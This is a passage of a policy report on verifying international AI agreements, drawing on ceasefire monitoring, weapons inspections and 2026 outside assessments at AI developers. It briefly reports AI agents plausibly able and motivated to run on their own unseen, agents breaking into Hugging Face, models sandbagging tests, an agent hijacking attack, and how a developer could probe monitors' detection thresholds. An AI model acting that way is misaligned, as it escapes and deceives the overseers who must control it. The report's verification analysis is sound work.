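The comparison with enforcement missions is also limited because the two types of mission followed different kinds of conflict. Every enforcement mission in the sample followed a war with at least three factions. More importantly, warring parties who invite monitors may want peace more than those who have soldiers imposed on them. Fortna partly answers this concern by showing that consent-based missions were less likely where the parties had signed a formal treaty, which is one sign of wanting peace. But a signature is an imperfect measure of what a government wants, and Fortna's statistics could adjust only for differences she could measure.

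Another weakness in the data probably makes the missions look less useful than they were. Historians are more likely to notice a ceasefire that collapses quickly if peacekeepers are there, so the sample probably omits more failures without peacekeepers than with them.

Fortna reached a similar view in her later book, which covers 60 civil wars. According to Columbia Magazine's *Pay for Peace*, the book's main finding was that the chance of renewed fighting within five years of a ceasefire was 50 to 80% lower with either a consent-based or an enforcement mission. Fortna told History News Network that the more heavily armed missions were not necessarily more effective. Charap and colleagues, who focused on wars between states, also found that third-party monitoring was associated with more durable peace. However, Fortna was one of their reviewers, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

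The evidence shows that missions without force can be useful, but it is much less informative about missions in powerful countries. Consent-based missions rarely went to states with large armies. India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines all resisted peacekeepers in their civil wars, and no missions went to civil wars in China or Russia. An average drawn mostly from weaker states may not apply to the United States and China, which can more easily refuse monitors or ignore them after admitting them.

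### Monitoring can also provoke violations

Roughly a third of the 2,107 ceasefires reached between 1989 and 2018 provided for monitoring, according to research reviewed in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025). Other recent work has found that the presence of third-party monitors correlates more strongly with a lasting ceasefire than any other factor does.

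Researchers usually give three reasons why monitoring helps. Monitors expose violations, so violators face worse consequences. They also help each side tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and they make secret cheating harder. Verjee accepts that monitoring generally helps but asks why fighting so often continues while competent monitors are present. He advised mediators in South Sudan's civil war and helped set up the body overseeing the country's 2015 peace agreement, before the government expelled him. His study also covers Kosovo, Sri Lanka and Ukraine, and draws on archives and more than 100 interviews.

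He argues that monitors can give the parties new reasons to break a ceasefire. A party can attack to send a message, knowing that the monitors will record the attack and pass the news on. A commander may also commit a small violation to find out what the monitors can detect, or whether anyone outside will punish it. The monitors' reports can help him by revealing which places the monitors cannot reach.

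Sensors have the same two effects. A party can show that it means to comply by leaving a drone or camera alone, but a party that resents being watched may shoot at the device. Verjee studied a few missions in depth, so he can show how monitoring provokes violations but not how often. His findings are compatible with Fortna's, because a mission could prevent many more violations than it provokes.

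A developer could test AI monitors in much the same way. It might run a series of small undeclared computing jobs to learn how large one must be before the monitors ask about it. It could blame each failure to declare a job on a clerical error. By the time it broke the limit in earnest, it would know what the monitors were likely to miss.

### When governments stop cooperating: Iraq and Iran

Monitors with a stronger legal mandate still depend on the host state. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. The order was binding and backed by economic sanctions and the threat of force. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but they still needed Iraqi officials to keep them safe, open doors and produce documents.

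UNSCOM achieved a great deal while Iraq cooperated, however grudgingly. It supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions and installed cameras at industrial sites that Iraq might have used to make weapons. Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for four years, until the inspectors exposed it in 1995, partly by tracing imports of the material in which bacteria grow. Iraq had bought far more than its hospitals could have used, and it could not alter the suppliers' records because it did not control them.

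UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments, including those of the United States and Britain, and depended on those governments for intelligence. This helped it find things Iraq was hiding but also gave spies a way in. Iraq ended all cooperation in October 1998, complaining of espionage among other things. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British aircraft began bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Other governments found it much harder to defend UNSCOM after that, and the Security Council replaced it at the end of the year.

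UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection mission in Iraq, had done better than it seemed at the time, since the banned weapons were gone. But the inspectors could not prove that the weapons were gone, and they were unable to continue inspections after 1998.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has had a similar experience in Iran since 2025. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran is legally required to let the agency's inspectors account for its nuclear material. North Korea's refusals had already shown that such a requirement does not guarantee access. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June.

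Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attacks. In early July a new law suspended cooperation and required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspections. The agency's inspectors left the country within days. Iran had in effect replaced standing consent with case-by-case consent, although its treaty obligations had not changed.

Some inspectors returned to Iran in late August, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. That agreement broke down after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions. In November the agency's board demanded information about the bombed sites and the enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. By then inspectors had visited some undamaged facilities but not the bombed enrichment plants. They could no longer verify the whereabouts of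 about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

Inspectors who lose sight of material for several months must reconstruct what happened in the meantime, mostly from records the government kept while they were away. A government can therefore do lasting damage to a monitoring record with a fairly brief suspension, without formally expelling anyone.

In both countries, the monitored government could point to a link between inspections and its enemies' military plans. An AI mission would face the same suspicion if its monitors came from rival governments. If monitors passed on even one secret outside their mandate, the host state would have a defensible reason to end the mission, even if the monitors were close to finding a breach.

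### What carries over to AI

Negotiators of an AI agreement should settle its definitions before the monitors arrive. If two governments limit the size of a training run without saying whether several linked runs count as one, they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether one of them had breached the limit. The Ukrainian experience suggests that adding the definition later would be very hard, especially if every party can veto changes.

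They could also agree in advance on the consequences of a violation. Charap and colleagues suggest treating interference with sensors as a violation, and having repeated non-compliance automatically trigger renegotiation. Both ideas would suit a data centre. If a developer disconnected a meter, the other parties could respond without waiting for the monitors to prove what the developer was hiding. The agreement would need to allow for equipment faults, perhaps by giving the developer a day or two to restore the connection.

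In some respects AI monitors would have an easier job. Charap and colleagues estimate that, at the staffing levels of past peacekeeping missions, about 330,000 people would be needed to watch the 3,300-kilometre front line in Ukraine. There are relatively few large data centres, they don't move, and their monitors would not be under fire. A small team could cover the declared sites, but not undeclared ones.

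Evidence would be much harder to get for an AI mission than for a ceasefire mission. Anyone near the front can see and hear shelling, and both armies in Ukraine had their own drones and satellites. Charap and colleagues therefore see a mission's sensors as a way to give a neutral referee independent evidence, rather than to tell the armies something they don't know. A training run, by contrast, happens inside a building. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not whether the centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

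AI monitors might therefore be the only outsiders who know whether a developer is complying. Their reports would be more useful than the OSCE's, because governments could not easily get the same information themselves. For the same reason, the monitors' mistakes would be harder to catch. Local people could film a bombardment that the OSCE missed, but the developer's employees may be the only other witnesses to a training run that AI monitors miss.

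The size of a single breach matters too. No single shell decided the war in Ukraine, so monitors could miss thousands and still describe the fighting reasonably well. But an AI agreement could fail because of one training run, so monitors would need a good chance of detecting that run, preferably before it finished, and a long record of smaller violations would be little help.

Researchers would also find it difficult to judge whether such a mission worked. Fortna could tell that peace had failed when a war started, whether or not peacekeepers were there to report it. But if a developer secretly broke a limit, an outside researcher might see the same violation-free reports as if it had complied. The parties would learn more by testing the monitors, for instance by having a developer stage an agreed practice breach without telling the monitoring team when.

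Monitors would also lose more information by leaving a data centre than by leaving a front line. The fighting in Ukraine remained visible after the OSCE left. If AI monitors had to leave a data centre for three months, they might find every chip still in its rack when they returned, but they would have to rely on the developer's logs to learn what the chips had been doing.

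## What have AI developers let outside assessors see so far?

Some AI developers have let outside assessors examine their models, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors work inside their offices. The assessors came by invitation and could not force the developers to show them anything, so their experience is the best available guide to what a developer will reveal to people it could turn away. Access grew considerably during the year, but the developers still controlled who came, what they saw and much of what they could publish.

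### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place outside safety evaluators inside Anthropic. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks and access badges and would see the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings without editorial control and tell the public what access Anthropic had refused them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the plan within hours, and Altman promised assessors at OpenAI "employee-like access".

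Until then, outside assessors had mostly worked with limited access, often remotely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

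The public report was unflattering, even though the developers had approved the disclosures. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without humans knowing.

Employee-like access would go much further. METR wrote in October that assessors would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An employee can open a file without negotiating for it and can ask a colleague what a strange log entry means. Such access is close to standing consent. An assessor limited to an agreed list of documents has standing consent only for those documents and must ask case by case for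 anything else.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend.

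METR is the only assessor with employee-level access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where assessors carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic compared METR's position in the top tier to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its inspectors.

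Anthropic has said that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with several other organisations.

METR published its first findings under the new access on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

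METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of ambiguous evidence, about which researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain.

Anthropic could also redact more than the news in October had suggested. CNA had reported that METR could publish without prior approval, with only limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. For the November assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though that assessment may have had separate terms. A right to remove whatever might help a competitor covers much of what an outsider would want to know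 about how a developer trains its models.

This distinction between assessor and reader would cause more trouble in an international mission. Anthropic was willing to show METR secrets that it would not show METR's readers, some of whom work for its competitors. If the United States and China sent a joint mission, the rival country's government would read the mission's reports, and some of the monitors might come from that country too.

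### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

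The four have different questions to answer. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

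METR will look for misbehaviour in a single OpenAI training run, the company's largest to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

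Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collects many of these terms in his newsletter thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, it will be helping to build the models it assesses.

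Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December, and the two sides plan to follow it with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. No results from either were available when the agreements were announced, so only the terms can be judged for now.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo Research will receive selected checkpoints and unreleased models, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged. METR will get checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from its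 one run.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of access. Transluce staff will have privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the models' raw reasoning and review many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They may request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

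OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. A monitoring mission would also need a way to appeal, though a committee on the developer's side could hardly settle a dispute between two governments.

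### What employees may say, and what assessors may publish

OpenAI controls conversations more tightly than documents. Apollo Research may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

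Apollo Research's agreement also restricts how it can use the conversations it does have. If an engineer tells an assessor that a safety test was skipped, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the test records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it still can't publish what the engineer said.

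The rule sensibly guards against engineers' mistakes and casual remarks taken out of context, but it works badly for information that nobody has written down. OpenAI can also infer from a request for attestation that somebody has talked. In a small team it may not be hard to guess who, and an engineer who knows this may keep quiet.

OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information in written evidence, even where the information supports Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. Transluce also controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

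Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee instead. This would be a serious gap in a monitoring mission, because governments that had agreed on limits to internal use would need to see those findings, even if nobody else did.

### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Critics say these terms fall far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees tell assessors what the assessors have missed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

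His point matters most for a monitoring mission, because its main job would be to check commitments. An assessor can learn a lot about whether a model is deceptive without learning whether the company delayed a training run as it had promised. None of the four assignments involved anything like counting chips or checking the size of a training run.

Some of the harshest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident in July. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access,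 and that nobody could explain why they had to after Altman's public commitment.

People dismissed by a company are not neutral witnesses. Mother Jones makes much the same case as they do, and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The magazine reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Those grounds are broad enough to cover most refusals, including legitimate ones.

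OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

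The reply reasonably defends the pilots, but it doesn't show that the promise was met. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own project, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The agreements are still worth having, because assessors will see unreleased models, raw reasoning and training records, which outsiders rarely saw a year earlier. No law required OpenAI to show them.

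The firings may limit what assessors learn more than any clause in the agreements does. Employees can't easily tell helpful candour from improper disclosure, and they have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over it. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, some will probably decide it is safest to tell assessors very little. Employees would be even more cautious with monitors from a foreign government, since they might fear prosecution as well as dismissal for speaking too freely.

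### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had already admitted outsiders twice that summer, on tighter terms. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another safety nonprofit, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They worked on OpenAI's premises and used material from the company they were investigating. OpenAI gave them only two days at first, but later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

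The three investigators did not have time to read everything. They wrote that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' outputs often left out key details, or were wrong or overconfident. More days on site would have helped, though perhaps not enough, because AI agents can produce records much faster than people can read them. A monitoring mission would face the same problem even with a generous mandate, and would also need to check whether the records a developer supplies are genuine and complete.

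METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test how well the company monitored its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. Developers worry that assessors could carry secrets to rivals, and these precautions were meant to prevent that.

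OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The assessors could not disclose the redactions independently. OpenAI later told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A mission that reported a fault would need the right to return to check the fix, or it would have to take the developer's word that the fault was gone.

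By November, Apollo Research and Transluce had both won the right to say how redactions affected their conclusions. This is encouraging because it suggests that assessors can improve their terms through bargaining and public criticism, even when they cannot compel companies to do anything. But it took a long time to get these fairly modest rights, even though the companies had publicly agreed to openness.

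### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to a common outline of checks, which Business Standard describes as having four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes any problems.

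On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set dates for the next steps, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

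The accord is voluntary, and the government neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards. A company could therefore give an auditor access like METR's at Anthropic, or let it only read a few documents and interview approved staff, and claim in either case to have kept its word. OpenAI already says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord leaves open later legislation, but compulsory audits would not depend on the companies' consent.

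Auditors under the accord would report to the board of the company they had audited. This may well help directors notice problems, but it would not show another government whether an American developer was complying with an international agreement. The two governments would have to agree separately on what they could see.

### Testing by government institutes

Government testers already examine models with developers' consent. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and with Britain's AI Security Institute. The British agreement is closer to an international mission because a foreign government body tests an American developer's models.

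OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI received early access to the product and later attacked the released version to look for weaknesses. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites.

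A team that left after its first look might well have reported the flaws were harmless. Early access helped because it let the testers learn how the system was built before they attacked it. Monitors could likewise benefit from seeing a developer's systems well before they have to judge a particular commitment.

Testing a product is much less intrusive than watching its development. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Testers can do much of this without learning how the developer trained the model or what else it is training. OpenAI also describes its partnerships as collaboration with allied governments, so its willingness to work with British testers is weak evidence that it would accept Chinese testers or that the US government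 would let it.

### Who controlled the terms

The developer controls the building, the accounts and the records, so in practice it can end any of these arrangements, even if doing so early would break a contract or embarrass it. The assessor can also leave, and can sometimes explain why in public.

| Arrangement | Who chose the assessor | Who set the scope | Who could redact | Who could end it in practice |
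|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four developers, early 2026 | Each developer agreed to work with METR | METR and the developers | Each developer approved disclosures of its non-public information | Either side |
| METR and Redwood's test of monitoring at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | OpenAI agreed to admit both | OpenAI and the assessors | OpenAI; the assessors could not independently disclose redactions | Either side |
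| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic gave | Anthropic; METR could disclose that it had done so | Either side |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | OpenAI | Both, but OpenAI can withhold information | OpenAI, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Either side |
| METR at OpenAI, one training run | OpenAI | Both; METR sets priorities within the run | OpenAI | Either side |
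| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Both, but OpenAI decides on extra access | OpenAI; no publication on internal-only models | Either side |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Either side |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company hires its own | Each company and its auditor | No common rule; reports go to the company's board committee | The company or its auditor |

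## What should the mission be mandated to check?

Unlike OpenAI's assessors, a mission's monitors would be there to check whether the parties were keeping their commitments, but they could check only what the mandate covered. The parties therefore have to describe each commitment precisely enough that an American and a Chinese monitor looking at the same records would reach the same conclusion.

### Why "make sure AI is safe" cannot be a mandate

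If the parties told the mission to make sure that a developer's models were safe, the monitors could test a model for a month, find nothing dangerous and still not know whether it was safe, because a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that even well-run tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives. Researchers can partly read a model's internal workings, but their methods are too immature to rule out hidden objectives either.

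Legislators have the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but sets no standard of accuracy and provides no way to check it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies a useful test, counting a rule as evaluation or verification only if it directs a particular actor to measure or check something specific. A requirement to hold an annual audit fails this test if it doesn't specify what the auditor must examine.

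In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would ideally have governments ban dangerous AI development itself, but they think the dangers are too poorly understood to write such a rule. They use the size of a training run as a rough substitute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise apply their constraints to how developers build and release AI, which outsiders can audit.

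*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No monitor could test for that, so any unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits is legally presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Monitors have to establish only whether somebody broke a limit.

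### Turning a goal into a claim

Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Suppose states A and B want to prevent sudden jumps in AI capability. Their claim needs an object, meaning the thing it is about, and they might choose training runs. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's weights, from its first training to later fine-tuning. Even this careful definition doesn't expressly settle whether several runs on the same model count together.

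The parties also need a threshold. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It also specifies how to count operations, since a developer could otherwise pick the method that gave the lowest total.

The place matters as much as the number, because monitors can check a claim about four declared data centres, but to check one about the whole of A's territory they would also need satellites and intelligence, and might still fail. The period matters because training can be fast. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, so monthly visits would reveal very little unless the monitors also had records of the days between them.

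A and B must then agree on the evidence, such as chip counts and job records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) divides the check on such evidence into whether the monitored party could have tampered with it and whether it is consistent and accurate. Finally, A and B need a standard of proof. Monitors will almost never report a breach if they must be certain of it, but they will sometimes accuse a compliant developer if suspicion is enough.

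These choices affect one another. A stricter limit may be safer, but it is much harder to verify. At the same chip speed, 10²⁴ operations take about 280,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour is one chip-hour). A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out a breach of a 10²⁴ limit by accounting for the chips' time, monitors would have to explain more than 99.6% of it. With a limit of 10²⁶, they would have to explain only about 61%. If a developer spread a forbidden run over a year, these figures would rise to 99.97% and 97%.

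### Which methods suit which goals?

Scher and Thiergart match verification methods to three goals, assuming that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. To find out where AI chips are, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Chips could eventually report their own location, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure way to do this was at least two years away.

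To verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, monitors first exclude sites that are too small for one. At the remaining sites, the operator keeps a register of jobs, and the monitors try to confirm enough of them to show that the unconfirmed chip time is too little for such a run. They could repeat some jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, or read the code. They could also restrict the flow of data between small groups of chips, which would stop the groups from training one model together but still let each group run models that answer customers' questions.

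The third goal is to verify that safety tests are authentic. Monitors need to know that the developer tested the right model, that neither side stole the other's secrets and that the test measured what it was meant to. Secure hardware could help with the first two of these conditions. Until it is ready, inspectors could watch the developer run the tests.

Giving inspectors more access can often substitute for verification technology, which helps if governments need a mission soon. But it may make consent harder to get, since a party that would accept a sealed device may refuse to let a foreign inspector read its code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded in July 2025 that, given serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. In 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it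 differs from Plan A*, a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reported that the technology was still not ready to deploy.

Shih and colleagues divide verification into three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Interviews and inspections fit most naturally under oversight, and meters or cameras in a data centre fit under infrastructure. Proof-based methods presumably include the cryptographic techniques that Lawfare describes, in which a developer runs agreed code on private data and outsiders can verify the result without seeing the data.

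The approaches suit different claims. Cryptography might prove which model ran on a particular chip, but not that an engineer failed to report an accident. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as a separate method, alongside software and hardware methods, and cautions that developers' own reports do not replace external checks. Proof also has some support in China, where Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research centre, favours tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.

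### Five claims the mission could check

| Claim | What monitors must see | How intrusive | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeds a compute limit | The chips, and records of nearly all their time | Moderate, or high if monitors read code | Fast, as developers need less computing for the same capability |
| No model is deployed before agreed tests | The results, and evidence that the tested and deployed models match | Moderate to high | Fast, as models outgrow the tests |
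| Stated safeguards operate during internal use | Every running copy of the model, and the safeguards on each | Very high | Fast, as developers change both tools and safeguards |
| The developer reports incidents by a deadline | The reports, and logs or staff that could reveal missing ones | Low for timing, high for completeness | Slowly, if the definition depends on what happened |
| The developer observes a pause | Whether chips are off or, if on, what they are doing | Low if chips are off, moderate otherwise | Very slowly for a shutdown, fast for a pause in training only |

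The compute limit is the easiest of these to state in numbers, but it can quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The limit also doesn't prevent gains from giving a finished model more computing time to work on each answer.

A claim about testing before deployment depends on what "deployment" means. Chinese rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. A mandate that borrowed this definition would not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research.

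Monitors can check that two copies of a model match by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the model's weights. But developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, so the parties have to decide how much change requires a new test. They also have to choose tests that work. A developer can make a model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself. Scher and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can reliably assess very advanced systems.

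Checking safeguards on internal use is harder still. Monitors would have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that the safeguards apply to each one. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising route is to keep the weights in a few closely watched data centres. Amodo, a hardware firm working on verification, suggests checking a narrower claim, that the model running on particular chips has passed certain tests. Monitors could check this without examining every safeguard, but they would learn nothing about copies elsewhere.

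Monitors can easily check the date on an incident report, but the parties have to decide when the reporting deadline starts. If an AI agent breaks into a computer on the 1st and the developer discovers it on the 9th, a three-day deadline could end on the 4th or the 12th. Counting from discovery is probably fairer, provided that the developer must also watch adequately for incidents. Monitors also need a way to find incidents that nobody reported. Whistleblowers and interviews are the obvious methods, and neither requires new technology. The mission should not treat a large number of reports as a bad sign, because that would reward developers for looking less carefully.

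A complete shutdown is probably the simplest claim to verify, but it would be extremely expensive. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require one, with inspectors and satellites confirming that data centres were off. If chips stay on to serve customers, the monitors have to distinguish that work from training. Scher and Thiergart's limits on data flow would help, but not with every threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, one isolated group of 128 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months, although it would need 25 years to reach 10²⁶.

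Slowing down is harder to check than stopping. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes defining thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then giving companies incentives to move resources to safer work. To verify that shift, monitors would need to know what the research was for, and they are unlikely to learn this from chip records alone.

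### The MIRI draft as a mandate

The MIRI draft sets specific rules. Developers may do training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only with approval and under monitoring. They may not use more than 10²³ operations to modify a model that existed before the agreement. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, and must update it at least every 90 days.

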